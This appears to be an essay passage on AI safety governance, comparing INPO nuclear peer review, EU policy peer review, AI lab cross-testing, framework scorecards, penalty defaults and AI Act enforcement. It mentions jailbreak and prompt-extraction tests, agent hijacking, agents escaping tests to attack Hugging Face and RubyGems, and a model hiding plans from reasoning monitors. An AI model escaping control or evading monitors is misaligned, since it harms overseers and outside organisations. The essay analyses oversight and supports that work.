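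Peer pressure sometimes worked only when the regulator also acted. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then sent the utility a scathing letter, and the utility's top executives left.

### How much INPO achieved

Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell by 80% between 1980 and 1990, and the number of times safety systems were triggered fell by 60% between 1985 and 1990. By these two measures, Dorf and Sabel call INPO "an unqualified success story".

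The plants clearly improved, but INPO's share of the credit is uncertain. Every American utility with a reactor joined, so there were no similar plants without peer review for comparison. During the same decade, the NRC posted more inspectors at the plants and tightened its requirements for control rooms and operator training. Utilities also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, since a stopped reactor earns nothing. For the period from about 2000, NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's trade association, credits INPO alongside the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator and the NRC's turn to rules that focus on the largest risks.

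The shutdown count is also an imperfect measure of danger. A utility can lower it by replacing sensors that trip too easily, which does little to prevent a meltdown. INPO probably made plants safer, because it gave every plant a way to learn from the others' mistakes, and the lack of one had contributed to Three Mile Island. But nobody can say how much of the 80% it accounts for.

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO's visiting teams or the NRC's inspectors finding it. The NRC's performance indicators for the plant showed no serious problem.

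Part of the explanation is that employees misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, as the operating company later admitted. But many engineers in the industry believed that boric acid would dry out on such a hot surface and do little damage. Reviewers who shared that belief could look at the white crust on the lid without alarm. The industry's response included INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), a guide to the attitudes that utilities should encourage in their staff.

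Critics have long objected to INPO's secrecy. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government did not have to release the INPO reports it held. Defenders reply that staff speak more openly in private, and that the public might overreact to small increases in risk. Dorf and Sabel think the critics overlook how many watchdogs see the reports, but they also find the secrecy excessive, because publishing figures on toxic chemicals had often led companies to release less of them. But publishing the reports would not have helped at Davis-Besse, because the reviewers did not know about the hole.

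### How EU governments reviewed one another's job policies

The EU has used peer review in employment policy with much weaker results. The process began in 1997, when unemployment was high and governments wanted to coordinate without giving the EU power over their labour laws. In 2000 they named the approach the Open Method of Coordination and extended it to other fields. Governments agreed on guidelines and targets, such as having 70% of working-age people in work by 2010. Each then wrote a national plan, which the others and the Commission reviewed. In a separate programme, a country presented one of its policies to visiting officials and experts, usually over a day or two.

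Researchers disagree about whether governments learned much from one another. In *Peer Review of Labour Market Programmes in the European Union* (2005), Bernard Casey and Michael Gold found that learning from the visits was mostly limited to a small circle of specialists, who had trouble spreading it at home. They also doubted that a programme that worked in one country would work in another with different institutions.

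Jonathan Zeitlin, Sabel's co-author, takes a more favourable view. In a 2005 collection of studies, he credited the method with putting new subjects on national agendas, improving statistics and getting ministries to work together. But he conceded that there were relatively few concrete cases of one government learning what works directly from another.

The EU's employment rate rose from about 62% in 2000 to 64% in 2010, and had been higher before the financial crisis. This is weak evidence for or against the method, because employment depends so heavily on the economy. A labour ministry cannot easily tell whether a training scheme or a boom put people in work, whereas a nuclear engineer can trace most emergency shutdowns to a cause.

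The participants also had less at stake than the utilities. French ministers lost nothing if Spain's job centres worked badly, and the officials who attended the reviews usually could not change the law. A group led by Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, concluded in 2004 that the method had fallen far short of expectations. The group wanted the Commission to praise and shame countries publicly, but the Commission avoided ranking them. Utility executives see their plants ranked in front of their peers every year.

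### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results on the same day in August. Both relaxed some outer safeguards so the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models.

In one test, OpenAI put a password in a model's hidden instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. The Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly on the easier version. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

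Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment, meaning a strong tendency to pursue harmful aims, in any of the models. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini to be, overall, aligned as well as its own models or better.

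The companies could not compare the models precisely, and OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. For one test, people had looked for prompts that defeated OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed those prompts to Claude. A good score could mean that Claude was robust, or only that it was vulnerable to different prompts. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes. When staff allowed for these in one jailbreak test, the Claude models did about as well as o3.

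The exchange gave both companies an outside check from people who build similar systems. Anthropic tried situations that OpenAI's usual tests did not emphasise, such as whether a model would blow the whistle on wrongdoing. But OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, so the exchange seems to have confirmed those priorities more than it changed them. It also covered only the models, and nobody from Anthropic spent two weeks at OpenAI asking engineers why they trained or monitored a model in a particular way. The later break-in at Hugging Face came from weaknesses in such practices, including tests that the company had left unmonitored.

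A second round has been slow to come. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies were already close to a new agreement before that year's series of security incidents.

### Governments and independent evaluators

Government institutes can test several companies' models without competing with any of them. In September 2025, OpenAI described what the American and British institutes had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser for its user. The American institute, CAISI, had combined two ordinary software flaws with a method of misleading the agent. About half the time, this let an attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute had sent more than a dozen reports of ways around the safeguards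 against biological misuse, after OpenAI gave it access to details that outsiders do not normally see.

These tests led to specific repairs, whereas no one has shown that the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic did. However, OpenAI chose to publish the account, and a company is more likely to describe flaws it has already fixed.

Independent groups such as METR do similar work. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their use of outside evaluators, but people questioned the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. An evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason not to offend it. The company can also decide how much time evaluators get and which version of the model they see.

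Evaluators of both kinds know a lot about testing, but most do not run a frontier company. INPO solves this by borrowing staff from other plants, who return to their employers with what they have learned. An AI company is very unlikely to let a rival's engineer watch its training runs for two weeks. It might accept former employees of several companies who work for a government institute and are bound by confidentiality. They would know the work, although their knowledge would soon go out of date.

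### Scoring the safety frameworks

Outsiders have also compared developers' published safety frameworks. The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It scores twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept.

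The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the subject, 50% that it covers the subject moderately well, and 100% that nobody could reasonably ask for more. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency. The final score weights four areas equally.

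Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind received 20% and xAI 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

| Area | Highest company score | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
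| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

The "peer ceiling" is the score of an imaginary company that copies the best answer on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 90% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 0% and 50%. Their averages are 45% and 25%, but a company that copied the better answer on both criteria would score 70%. The actual peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median score, so most developers could improve substantially by adopting what a rival has already promised.

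The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from older industries. Seven of the twelve frameworks give internal auditors no role, and only Anthropic's describes in detail an executive responsible for risk. In other areas, companies have little to copy. None scored above 10% for having a way to discover kinds of risk not yet listed, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

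Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. They scored whether companies had made commitments, without assessing how good those commitments were or whether companies kept them. A company could earn a high score for a clear threshold that was far too high. It could also break its promise, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without publishing the test results its framework called for. Scoring also involves judgement. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21%, while another group's scorecard, which covers more than the frameworks, gives it 5%. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

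Companies had no duty to respond to these scores, and the scores went out of date quickly. For example, the researchers judged Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. This kind of review is almost the reverse of INPO's, since anyone can read the scores and the reasons for them, but the reviewers have no access inside the companies.

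### Rivals as reviewers

In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost little competitive advantage by showing visitors how they maintained their pumps. Some plants have since had to compete in electricity markets, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has survived. Competition therefore does not rule out peer review, at least when companies already practice it and sell an identical product.

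AI developers compete for the same customers, and what they know about safety is often commercially useful. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a detailed test of dangerous abilities can show a rival how far ahead a company is. INPO faces a milder form of this problem with companies that design new types of reactor. Place says the companies want to protect their intellectual property, and INPO is drawing up non-disclosure agreements so that it can talk to them.

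The small number of developers also makes honest reviewing harder. INPO can usually choose reviewers from dozens of plants. With only three or four leading AI companies, the same few would review each other repeatedly. Each might hold back criticism in the hope of lenient treatment, or exaggerate it to win customers. They might also share a blind spot, as the nuclear engineers did about boric acid. If every developer relied on reading its models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, reviewers from any of them could miss a model that had learned to leave its plans out of that reasoning.

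Competition law limits what rivals may agree to do. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had held technical meetings with Daimler and agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission accepted that some of the carmakers' technical cooperation was legitimate.

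AI companies can probably tell one another about a newly found jailbreak without breaking competition law. They would run a greater risk if they agreed on how much testing is enough, or agreed to delay their releases, even for the sake of safety. The carmakers' case also shows why the law should not simply exempt such agreements, since companies that set a common standard can use it to spare themselves the cost of doing better. Stelling and colleagues see a similar danger in frameworks that measure a company's risk against what its competitors are doing, because standards could then fall across all of them.

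Reviews of AI models also go out of date faster than reviews of reactors. A reactor may run for sixty years, so reviewers who return every two years or so find much the same machine each time. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, about three weeks before it published the results of the exchange on its older models. Findings could stay useful for longer if reviewers examined how a company trains, tests and monitors its models, because those practices change more slowly than the models. Continuous data of the kind INPO collects would help too, if developers could agree on what to report.

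### Is there a shared interest?

An AI developer might gain customers from a rival's accident, whereas a utility gained nothing from an accident at another company's plant. Suppose that reviewing a rival would lower the rival's chance of a serious incident this year from 5% to 4%. Suppose that such an incident would cost the reviewing company $10 billion through new restrictions and lost public trust, but bring it $4 billion worth of the rival's customers. The reviewer would lose a net $6 billion from an incident, so lowering the chance of one by a percentage point is worth $60 million to it. If the customers were worth $12 billion, the reviewer would gain a net $2 billion from an incident and would have a financial reason not to help prevent it.

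Developers' shared interest is therefore probably strongest in preventing the worst disasters, which could bring severe restrictions on everyone, and weaker in preventing an embarrassing data leak. Unfortunately, peer reviewers get most of their practice from smaller events. Developers also have more to gain from moving fast than utilities did. A utility did not capture the national market by finishing its reactor first, but an AI company may hope to do something like that.

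Still, the largest American developers have begun to cooperate. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

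Fear of a common loss is only part of the reason. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on a Chinese financial news site, that this plan stalled after the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The working group has not decided whether the new body should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some members think has too few resources to do it.

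Standards and certified auditors would not by themselves amount to peer review. The plans do not yet include visits by people from other companies or an annual meeting where chief executives see how they rank, the two practices that made INPO unusual. The body could add both later. Rankings would be easier to add because they need not reveal how a company trains its models.

Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be part of the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Place faces a similar gap in nuclear power, where INPO has had little contact with some of the companies designing very small reactors, even though a serious accident at one of those reactors would hurt every utility that runs a large one. Some people in the AI industry have the opposite worry, that the founders will write standards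 that keep smaller competitors out.

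## Who takes part, and what compels them

A developer can stay out of a voluntary standards body, and a member can leave when the standards become expensive. Governments that want AI companies to report and compare their results therefore need a way to compel the unwilling ones. They cannot order a company to follow the right rule when nobody knows what that rule is. The usual answer in democratic experimentalism is the penalty default.

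### Where penalty defaults come from

Courts fill gaps in contracts with default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Lawyers had mostly assumed that courts should pick the rule most parties would have wanted. In 1989 the American scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes pick a rule that one side dislikes, so that that side has to reveal information to escape it. They called this a penalty default.

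One example is the 1854 English case Hadley v Baxendale. A mill in Gloucester stood idle with a broken crankshaft, and a carrier was late delivering the shaft to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The millers sued for their lost profits. The court refused because a carrier would not normally expect a whole mill to depend on one shaft. The ruling has since given customers with an unusual amount at stake a reason to tell the carrier in advance, so that the carrier can take more care or charge more. If carriers had to pay for every loss, these customers could keep quiet and pay the ordinary price.

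Regulators can use the same method on firms. Under Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in 1986, a business must warn people before exposing them to a chemical that the state lists as causing cancer or birth defects, unless it can show that the exposure is too small to matter. Companies usually resist official limits on chemicals, but this law gave them a reason to help the state set them, because without an official number each company had to prove its own case in court. But many businesses found it cheaper to post a warning sign than to show that their exposures were small enough, and California now has signs in car parks and hotels that tell people very little. A penalty default gives firms no reason to share information if they can easily live with it.

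### Is it just the old threat of the state?

In *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?* (2012), the German political scientist Tanja Börzel questioned how far Sabel and Zeitlin's concept differs from existing ones. Political scientists already had a phrase, the "shadow of hierarchy", for cooperation that rests on a threat of state command. For example, packaging companies might voluntarily agree to a recycling scheme because a minister has promised to pass a law if they do not. In *European Governance* (2007), Börzel applied the phrase to the EU, where she found mostly negotiation and competition in the shadow of hierarchy, and hardly any networks that systematically involve private actors.

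On this view, experimentalists mistake an effect of state power for an alternative to it. Some of the evidence on peer review fits this view. When EU governments reviewed one another's job policies, they faced no serious threat and learned little from each other. INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had little effect until the federal regulator shut the plant down.

Sabel and Zeitlin reply that the shadow of hierarchy works only if the state could write a tolerable rule itself. In the recycling example, the minister has already drafted a workable law. The industry will accept any scheme that suits it slightly better than that law, so the draft largely determines the outcome. Under uncertainty, the minister has no such draft and can only threaten something crude, such as a ban on the packaging, which would hurt shops and customers too. The threat makes the companies negotiate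 but doesn't specify what they should agree on, so they have to work that out from one another's results. Similarly, the nuclear regulator could close the Peach Bottom plant without knowing how to run it well.

This answers the charge that experimentalism adds nothing, but it means accepting that somebody must hold the power to command. It also exposes a weakness in penalty defaults. The more an outcome would hurt everyone, the less firms will believe officials would choose it.

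### What Brussels can threaten

The European Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose AI models, order corrections and impose fines on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The Commission can now demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with sales of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million, and one with sales of €100 million up to €15 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market and can fine a company just for refusing to answer an information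 request.

Restricting market access comes closest to a penalty default, because the Commission can keep a model out of Europe without knowing how to make it safe. The fine for withholding information works similarly. Fines for breaking the main safety duties are more conventional, since the Commission must first show what the developer should have done.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, and it later asked for more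 information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the topics: the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, what the companies had changed since, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that the formal investigations Bloomberg reported in early December had not yet begun, and could open that month or be delayed until January. It quotes the Commission as having "only sent requests for information". The legal basis is also uncertain. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) had questioned whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, since the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the law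 covers this. If the exemption applies, the Commission's threat will not cover the research stage, where agents have done the most damage.

The threat also depends on having people to carry it out. The EU's new enforcement team started with 38 members (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain thinks the AI Office needs at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for full enforcement, so its estimate may be high, but 38 people are few for an industry whose leading companies release several models a year.

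Suppose a company would lose €20 million in staff time and secrets by sharing its test results in full, and €300 million if it were excluded from Europe for a few months. If it sees a 5% chance of being excluded for refusing to share, the expected cost of refusing is €15 million, so it refuses. At 10%, the expected cost is €30 million, so it shares. The Commission can raise that probability by hiring inspectors and using its powers in a case where it has good evidence.

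The Commission can more credibly threaten to delay a new model than to withdraw one already in use, because nobody relies on a model before its release. Once hospitals and companies rely on a model, withdrawing it would hurt them as well as the developer.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

A milder penalty default backs the voluntary Code. A developer that does not sign must still obey the AI Act but has to prove its compliance another way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

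About 26 companies were among the first to sign in the summer of 2025 (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and many smaller European firms to which the chapter on severe risks does not apply. xAI signed only that chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025) and called the rest "overreach". TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed, and the September 2026 list has none either.

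Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That complaint has some merit, since a penalty default is meant to put pressure on companies, but the pressure evidently wasn't enough to make Meta sign.

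The signatories have since set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could become the forum for comparison that the AI Act does not provide. However, consistency is a different aim from finding out whose method works better. A forum of signatories would also leave out Meta and the Chinese developers, whose methods may differ most from the signatories'.

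### The weaker American threat

In September 2026, AI executives signed an accord to police themselves. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) called it "morally binding". A company that breaks the accord may lose some goodwill, but doing so doesn't trigger a harsher rule. However, the White House told three developers to agree on standards before the government went further. This creates a weak "shadow of hierarchy", because the companies may fear what the government would do next.

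State laws add a little pressure. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. The governor's proposed emergency shutdown power and the Senate draft on unsafe models would be much stronger threats, but neither is law, and federal preemption could remove the states' threats before Congress creates its own.

### Legal protection as a reward

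Governments can also reward companies for taking part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting them from some lawsuits. Congress or a state legislature would create a commission to license several private governance bodies. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, certify developers that volunteered, and audit them once a year. Victims could not sue a certified developer for damages when a customer misused one of its models.

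If a fraudster used a certified company's model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the company, unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This protection would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models. If an agent escaped from a developer's test and attacked another business, as happened to Hugging Face, that business could still sue the developer.

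Developers might choose whichever body had the weakest requirements. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection. A careful company would therefore have good reason to avoid a lax certifier that also certified careless companies.

The reward depends on companies fearing lawsuits, and Ball thinks they should. He argues that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards, and that one bad ruling could hold back the whole American industry. Lawsuits are therefore already a kind of penalty default in the United States, although nobody designed them as one. If Congress shielded developers from state liability law without asking for anything in return, American governments would lose one of their strongest means of getting developers to cooperate.

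Like the experimentalists, Ball wants the private bodies to try different methods. He suggests that legislators could eventually judge them by results, such as the number of incidents that caused injury or damage. But the bodies would compete for customers, and he would not require them to share what they learn. The market would also be very small. With three bodies and six developers, each body would have two clients on average, and losing one could halve its income. Credit-rating agencies had a similar weakness before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks had created, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed.

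Ball acknowledges that a private body would have to recruit some of its experts from the industry it oversees. He suggests making them sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and capping the proportion of staff from AI companies. These measures would reduce individual conflicts of interest, but not the body's dependence on its clients' fees.

### When companies can afford to wait

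Sabel and Zeitlin's second condition for experimentalism is that no actor can impose a solution without taking account of the others. A handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models and employ many of the people who can interpret it. This gives them great influence, but they cannot dictate the rules because they compete with one another and disagree about regulation, and because the EU can close a large market to any of them.

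However, companies that do well without rules have no need to dictate them. Farmers and towns that fail to agree on how to care for a river all get dirty water, but when governments and developers fail to agree on a safety standard, the developers keep training and selling models. They can therefore get their way by waiting. A penalty default makes delay bad for them too, and without one the second condition is probably not met for frontier AI, even though no single company dominates.

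Close cooperation also risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Even without bribery, officials who rely on companies for data and explanations may gradually adopt the companies' view of what is reasonable. Experimentalists count on comparing firms to prevent this, since an official can hardly accept that something is impossible once another firm has done it. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they all prefer lenient rules, so officials will see fewer such examples.

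Several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves. In the open letter, which Uuk summarises, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has begun to look for other sources of information. It has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build products on the models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

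### How democratic is it?

Voters can dismiss a government every few years, but they can't tell from an election result whether a reading programme or safety test works. Experimentalists argue that dynamic accountability to peers, together with a role for the people a decision affects, can fill part of this gap between elections. Sabel and Zeitlin think that in the EU, comparisons can unsettle comfortable national administrations and give citizens grounds to challenge them, without replacing parliaments.

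John Erik Fossum, a Norwegian political scientist, finds the theory useful for describing policymaking in a body as varied as the EU. But in *Reflections on experimentalist governance* (2012), he argues that nobody can judge its contribution to democracy without paying more systematic attention to representation. A member of parliament represents voters, who can choose someone else at the next election, but it is often unclear whom an expert in a working group represents or who could remove that person. *New Governance fatigue?* criticises the EU's newer methods of governing more harshly, for their "dubious democratic credentials" and for suppressing political conflict.

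An experimentalist can reply that the legislature still sets the framework goal and can take back the powers it has delegated. That reply is reasonable when the goal is fairly definite, as good water status became, but weaker for frontier AI, where much of the goal is still open. Under the Code of Practice, each developer decides how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's supervision. Peers can judge whether a developer has estimated the risk properly, but they have no special authority on the political question of how much risk other people should bear for the sake of better AI products.

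### Local freedom and the poor

Local discretion can also hurt people who have little power. In 1996 Congress replaced a federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families with fixed grants to the states, which gained wide freedom to decide who would get help and how much. David Super, an American expert on antipoverty law, argued against democratic experimentalism in *Laboratories of Destitution* (2008), saying that this kind of discretion had harmed the people the programmes were meant to serve. States could meet federal requirements partly by cutting their rolls, whatever happened to the families that lost aid. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, an American think tank, 68 of every 100 poor families with children received cash assistance in 1996, and 23 did in 2014. Both figures count only poor families, so the drop does not simply reflect parents escaping poverty through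 work.

Dorf and Sabel had already called the 1996 reform an "admonitory illustration" of what can happen when Congress gives up its authority without providing an experimentalist alternative. The states received freedom, but no effective duty to find out which of them served poor families best. The distinction is fair, but it does not fully answer Super's criticism. Some legislators wanted less poverty, while others mainly wanted fewer people on welfare and so had little interest in measuring poverty. And if the theory's defenders can dismiss every failure as incomplete experimentalism, the theory cannot be tested.

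Dorf and Sabel consider the danger that decentralisation gives local bosses power over the weak. They reply that local bodies in their design must justify their choices against results elsewhere, and that courts would protect people's right to take part. They also assume that organisations often work better when they include people who previously had no say, so comparing results should help inclusion spread. Their best evidence comes from Chicago, where residents worked with the police on local problems. Studies found that poor neighbourhoods used the new arrangements successfully as often as rich ones.

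Another worry is that rich people and large companies will take over the process unless a government first redistributes wealth and breaks up corporate power. Dorf and Sabel concede that inequality weakens the poor in bargaining. But they argue that elites often split, especially in confusing times, and that one faction may then ally with people who have less. They add that past transfers of money often failed because governments spent it badly, and that experimentation could correct this. They admit that their answer to this worry is "no more than a credo".

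AI companies have split, for example over federal oversight of their planned standards body, but the public had no obvious part on either side. The Chicago evidence is also hard to apply to AI, because residents could see whether drug dealing on their corner had stopped, whereas hardly anyone outside a laboratory can tell whether a model's safeguards work. Even people directly affected may not know enough to take part. The RubyGems team went four months without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

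### Who wrote the Code of Practice

If ordinary people cannot judge a safeguard, they depend on organisations with the staff to judge it for them. Such organisations helped shape the Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The stakeholders included developers, small companies, academics, safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025 and finished in July, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

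We can't tell from the number of participants whose comments changed the text. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that the organisers had given developers privileged access. Developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while civil society groups had fewer chances to make their case. The Commission could answer that developers knew most about the models and would have to carry out the commitments. Experimentalists want officials to draw on such knowledge, but they also want other participants who can challenge it.

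Meta thought the Code went too far, and Google warned when it signed that the rules could slow Europe's AI industry. But Google also wrote that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first, and that it appreciated the chance to comment. Wayne Cleghorn, a lawyer who took part in a working group, called the text a consensus, according to TechInformed.

The first draft of the Code listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The third moved it to a list of additional risks that developers might consider, over the objections of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group. The final Code does not include it among the four risks that every signatory must examine. Lobbying may not fully explain the change, because discrimination often arises in particular uses of AI, such as hiring, which other parts of the Act cover. Still,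 developers would have wanted the change, and the process seems to have given them more influence than the groups that spoke for affected people.

The AI Act's Advisory Forum now gives those groups a more regular place. It has commercial and non-commercial members, and it can advise the Commission but cannot overrule it. The forum held only its second meeting in November 2026, sixteen months after the experts had finished the Code. At that meeting it elected a chair from each side, with Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe representing the non-commercial members. The AI Office also briefed the forum on its enforcement work and on recent AI incidents.

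## Revising the rules as fast as capabilities change

In the sixteen months between the final Code of Practice and the Advisory Forum's second meeting, OpenAI released everything from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Regulators who want to learn from experience have to change the rules while its lessons still apply to the models people are using.

### Where the time goes

A review cycle has five parts. Somebody has to observe an event, report it, compare it with what happened elsewhere, decide what to change, and apply the new rule. If *T* is the length of the whole cycle, then

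*T* = observing + reporting + comparing + deciding + applying.

The parts of *T* can be very unequal, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. The break-in was under way by 9 July 2026. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and published its technical report on 26 August. California took until 18 November to compare the summer's incidents with its law and propose changes. A bill introduced there this winter would normally reach the governor by early autumn 2027 and take effect on 1 January 2028, which makes *T* almost 18 months. Observing and reporting took seven weeks, while deciding would take about ten or eleven months. Legislators could avoid the wait for January by passing the bill as an urgent measure, which needs a two-thirds majority.

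OpenAI changed its monitoring rules within about seven weeks of the break-in. A company's managers can change its rules much faster than a legislature can pass a law, but those rules bind only that company.

### How much a capability grows in one cycle

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is the time horizon, developed by the research group METR. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the agent usually finishes much sooner.

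If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) during a review cycle of *T* months. METR updated its measurements in November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the earlier plot had shown a doubling every four months, and the update found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. METR (2026) had put the doubling time at 196 days over a longer period that started with much older models.

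| Review cycle | Growth if *D* is 4 months | Growth if *D* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |
| 6 years | about 262,000 times | about 1,200 times |

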